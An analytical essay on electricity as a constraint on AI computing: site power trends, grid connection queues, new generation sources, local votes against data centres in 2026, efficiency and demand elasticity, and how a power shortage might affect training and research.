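The biggest sites are growing much faster than the total. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At these rates, power grows 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold. The ratio, about 1.4, matches Epoch AI's estimate that AI hardware gets about 40% more energy-efficient each year.

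As of 2025, the power needed to train a frontier model was doubling every year. If a 2025 run could use all 300 megawatts at Colossus, a run on the same trend would need 2.4 gigawatts in 2028 and almost 10 in 2030. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. Planned construction roughly matches the trend until then, but a 2030 run would need a site about four times as large, or several sites working together. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

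Forecasts of total demand are less reliable. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the American electricity research institute EPRI, forecast that AI's power demand in the United States would grow from 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030, according to S&P Global. A few months later, Epoch AI put worldwide AI capacity at about 30 gigawatts. The two figures cover different areas and may count different things, but the gap suggests that the 5-gigawatt estimate was low.

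### Waiting for a connection

Before connecting a large new user or power station, a grid operator simulates the network at peak demand, works out which lines and substations would overload, and quotes a price for upgrading them. If the customer accepts, the utility builds the upgrades. Operators take requests in order of arrival, so a developer with a finished building may have to wait behind one that hasn't found land.

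When a project drops out of the queue for a grid connection, the grid operator may have to redo its studies of the projects behind it, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. Of the connection requests American operators have received since 2000, 72% were withdrawn. The median power station waited under 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centres go through a similar but separate queue, so the 55-month figure doesn't measure their wait.

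By October 2025, requests to connect data centres in Texas totalled 143.5 gigawatts, though the state's main grid had never supplied more than 85.9 gigawatts at once. Many of these requests are speculative or duplicates. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, wrote in December 2025 that barely more than a gigawatt had been approved in twelve months, according to OODA Loop's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*.

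Equipment deliveries are also slow. A large transformer used to take 6 to 12 months to arrive and now takes 24 to 48, according to Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*. A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but a high-voltage line takes about twice as long. Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power* reported in 2025 that manufacturers of new gas turbines had orders to fill until 2030.

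Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for AI and that the hard part is delivering it. It proposes auctioning faster places in the queue for grid connections, so that serious projects can overtake speculative ones. The diagnosis is mostly persuasive, but the article also reports that the Texas grid operator expects a power shortage in summer 2028 and that PJM, the largest American grid operator, couldn't buy enough future generating capacity in 2025. Faster connections would help, because many new power stations are also waiting in the queue, but those stations still have to be built.

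### Which new sources can arrive in time?

On-site gas generation is the fastest way to add a large amount of power. When xAI's Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft signed deals for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site power in 2026, and that Google plans 930 megawatts of turbines derived from jet engines at one campus and 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming. These smaller machines let developers avoid some of the wait for large turbines.

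Many on-site projects will never run, however. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, developers had proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity, but only 5.6 gigawatts were under construction. Power demand at AI sites also changes quickly and by large amounts, which is hard to match with gas plants, so the IEA expects on-site batteries to become essential, Enlit World reports.

Solar panels with batteries avoid the turbine shortage. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) describes an off-grid design that gets about 90% of its energy from the sun and 10% from gas, which keeps the batteries affordable. If panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, a constant 1-gigawatt load needs at least 3.6 gigawatts of panels to cover that 90%, plus batteries for the night. The design takes a lot of land and upfront money, but its parts are easier to get than turbines. Solar output on the Texas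 grid peaked at 4 gigawatts in December 2020 and at almost 30 by September 2025.

Demand can also be flexible. Grids are short of capacity for only a few hours a year, so a data centre that agrees to cut its use in those hours needs fewer upgrades. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI has offered up to 1,000 megawatts of demand at a Georgia campus as backup for the grid. At $8.5 billion a year, each idle hour at a 1-gigawatt site costs about $1 million. Fifty such hours would cost $50 million, or 0.6% of the yearly total, which is a small price if the site connects even a month earlier.

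Nuclear power takes longer to add, and the quickest option is to restart a closed reactor. In 2024 Constellation Energy announced that it would spend about $1.6 billion to bring back an 835-megawatt unit at Three Mile Island for Microsoft, with a target of 2028. New small reactors won't arrive before the next decade, according to Panorama. Amazon wants twelve of them, totaling 960 megawatts, and Google has contracted for 500 megawatts by 2035. Modern Power Systems reports that conditional deals for small reactors have grown from 25 to 45 gigawatts since the end of 2024, but these deals don't commit anyone to completing a reactor.

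Technology companies are also interested in advanced geothermal power, which uses drilling methods from the oil and gas industry to reach hot rock in more places. Fervo Energy, the best-known developer, planned to deliver its first 100 megawatts in Utah in 2026. Data centres in orbit would have nearly constant sunlight and would not have to wait for a grid connection. An expert in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* calls them "in principle doable", though nobody has worked out how to launch and maintain them at scale.

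| Source | First large delivery | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas | 2024 | 422 MW at Memphis; 5 GW of deals at Microsoft | About $3.5 billion for 1 GW, plus fuel |
| Flexible demand | As soon as a grid operator accepts it | Up to 1 GW at one campus | About $1 million per idle hour for 1 GW |
| Solar with batteries and some gas | One to five years for the solar plant | At least 3.6 GW of panels for a steady 1 GW | High at the start, then little fuel |
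| Restarted nuclear | 2028 target | 835 MW | About $1.6 billion |
| Advanced geothermal | 2026 target | 100 MW at first | Unproven at large scale |
| New small reactors | 2030s | 45 GW of conditional deals | Unproven |
| Orbital data centres | No credible date | None yet | Unknown |

Gas, solar and flexible demand are therefore the only new sources likely to make much difference before 2030. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* similarly estimates that the two slowest options, new nuclear plants and transmission lines, are five to ten years away, so a reactor deal signed in 2026 is weak evidence of how much compute a company will have in 2028.

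### Would more power be enough?

Power limits compute only when a company has more chips than it can power. Suppose a company has a 1-gigawatt site, which can run 590,000 accelerators. If the company can buy only 400,000, it will use 680 megawatts, and more power would not increase its compute. If it has 800,000 accelerators, 210,000 of them will be idle until it gets more power.

Plentiful electricity hasn't made up for China's shortage of advanced chips, which results from American export controls and limited domestic production. Rui Ma, who follows Chinese technology, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). But the three largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States.

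Chips and memory are scarce elsewhere too. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data and advanced packaging to join that memory to the processor. In its November outlook, the International Energy Agency lists both, along with power equipment, among the bottlenecks it expects to persist. Even so, the total computing power of each year's new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Hardware gets about 40% more efficient each year, so each year's new chips need about 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's. The grid would have to keep meeting this growing demand, and it isn't used to growth on that scale.

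In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on training, followed by chip manufacturing. By December 2025, it was arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Its study of a hypothetical national AI project also found that chips would run short before power, though a government could override permit requirements and local objections that stop a private company.

Capital may be the next limit. If three quarters of the 120 gigawatts due by 2030 are for AI, they would cost about $4 trillion at $44 billion per gigawatt, which happens to match the International Energy Agency's estimate of data-centre investment over the same period. In June 2026, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They would then have to draw on savings,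 borrow or sell shares, which would make them more dependent on investors' confidence. Projects that can't get power are also harder to finance, so a power shortage can be mistaken for a capital shortage.

The evidence suggests that the main limit on compute differs from place to place. Power and grid connections limit particular sites in the United States and parts of Europe, chips limit China, and memory and packaging limit everyone to some degree. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues that electricity is the constraint in the United States, which is true for a company that has money and chips on order but no grid connection.

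### The votes of November 2026

Access to power also depends on local consent. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Other trackers count as many as 47 measures because they disagree about which to include.

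Nearly half the ballot measures on data centres were in Ohio. Urbana banned them outright with 76% in favour, and Hubbard did so with 77%. One Kansas community passed a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports local campaigners' estimate that technology companies and their allies had outspent them by about 100 to 1.

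National Law Review found that many measures restricting data centres apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. The Mother Jones claim that every community but Harwood either banned data centres or halted all planned ones is therefore too strong.

By the same arithmetic, 25 megawatts would run about 15,000 accelerators. In 100 days they could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, so a site within the cap could train most of the Claude models of 2026. A relatively small data centre can therefore train a large model, but the cap would rule out the gigawatt campuses that companies want for much larger runs and for serving millions of users.

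So far, local opposition has delayed little data center capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans across the country had held up three developments totaling 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts expected to come online by 2027. A developer blocked in one town can often try another, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts.

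State and national rules would be harder to avoid. Campaigners in Ohio want a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would apply the 25-megawatt cap to the whole state, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Texas matters even more because of the size of its queue. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Bernie Sanders and several newly elected Democrats want a national moratorium.

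Investors took the votes seriously, and the Nasdaq 100 lost about $1.8 trillion in value afterwards, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). Utilities reacted less strongly, and Duke Energy kept its $103 billion construction plan. If moratoriums spread to a few large states, a lack of public consent could limit American AI more than chip supply does by 2028, but one round of local votes isn't enough to show that it will.

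### Does efficiency solve the problem?

Better chips and smaller models could in theory do the same work with less power, and the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen very fast. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in early 2025, some people expected demand for electricity to fall. According to Latitude Media, the alarm about falling demand had faded a few months later, and training new models was taking more energy.

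The usual explanation is the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper to use and so raises total consumption. Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of demand, here the percentage by which use of computing rises when its cost falls by 1%. Suppose a new chip does 1.4 times as much computing for the same money and electricity. If the elasticity is 0.5, use rises 18% and electricity consumption falls 15%. If it is 1.5, use rises 66% and electricity consumption rises 18%.

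The price elasticity of demand for AI seems to have been well above 1 until recently, since providers' revenue kept growing while the price of a given ability fell sharply. But better models and new products also raised demand, so lower prices explain only part of that growth. The most recent evidence for an elasticity above 1 is weaker. Ramp, which tracks business spending, found that companies' AI spending barely grew in August and September 2026 even though they used AI more, which is roughly what an elasticity near 1 would produce.

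When power is the binding constraint, the elasticity of demand matters less. A company with a fixed grid connection and unmet demand will use every watt it saves to run more chips. A 40% gain in efficiency then means 40% more computing for the same electricity bill. This eases the shortage by getting more work done, but it doesn't reduce the load on the grid.

### Smaller models or slower progress?

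A power shortage favours models that use less energy per useful answer, which aren't always the smallest. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, the large model answered briefly and used a third as much compute per query as the small one, so a fixed power supply could serve about three times as many people with it. A sparse model can use even less energy. On easy questions that don't need long reasoning, a small model clearly saves power.

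A power shortage also gives companies little reason to shrink their largest training runs, at least at first. A run the size of Grok 4's takes the equivalent of ten days at a 1-gigawatt site. The world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, so such a run would use well under 1% of a year's computing. A large company has only part of that capacity, but it could protect the run by cutting back on other uses, such as service to free users or long agent jobs.

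If the power available for each training run stayed at today's level while everything else improved, more efficient chips would still let training compute grow about 1.4-fold a year. Better methods would triple that, so effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, compared with 12- to 15-fold when training compute grows four- to fivefold. On a log scale, the power limit would remove about 45% of the yearly gain, somewhat less than if training compute did not grow at all.

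A power shortage would be more likely to reduce research. By one estimate, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a company that protects its flagship training run and its paying customers will have to cut experiments. Researchers would then be slower to find better methods, including those that make small models good, even though a long shortage could push companies towards more efficient models.
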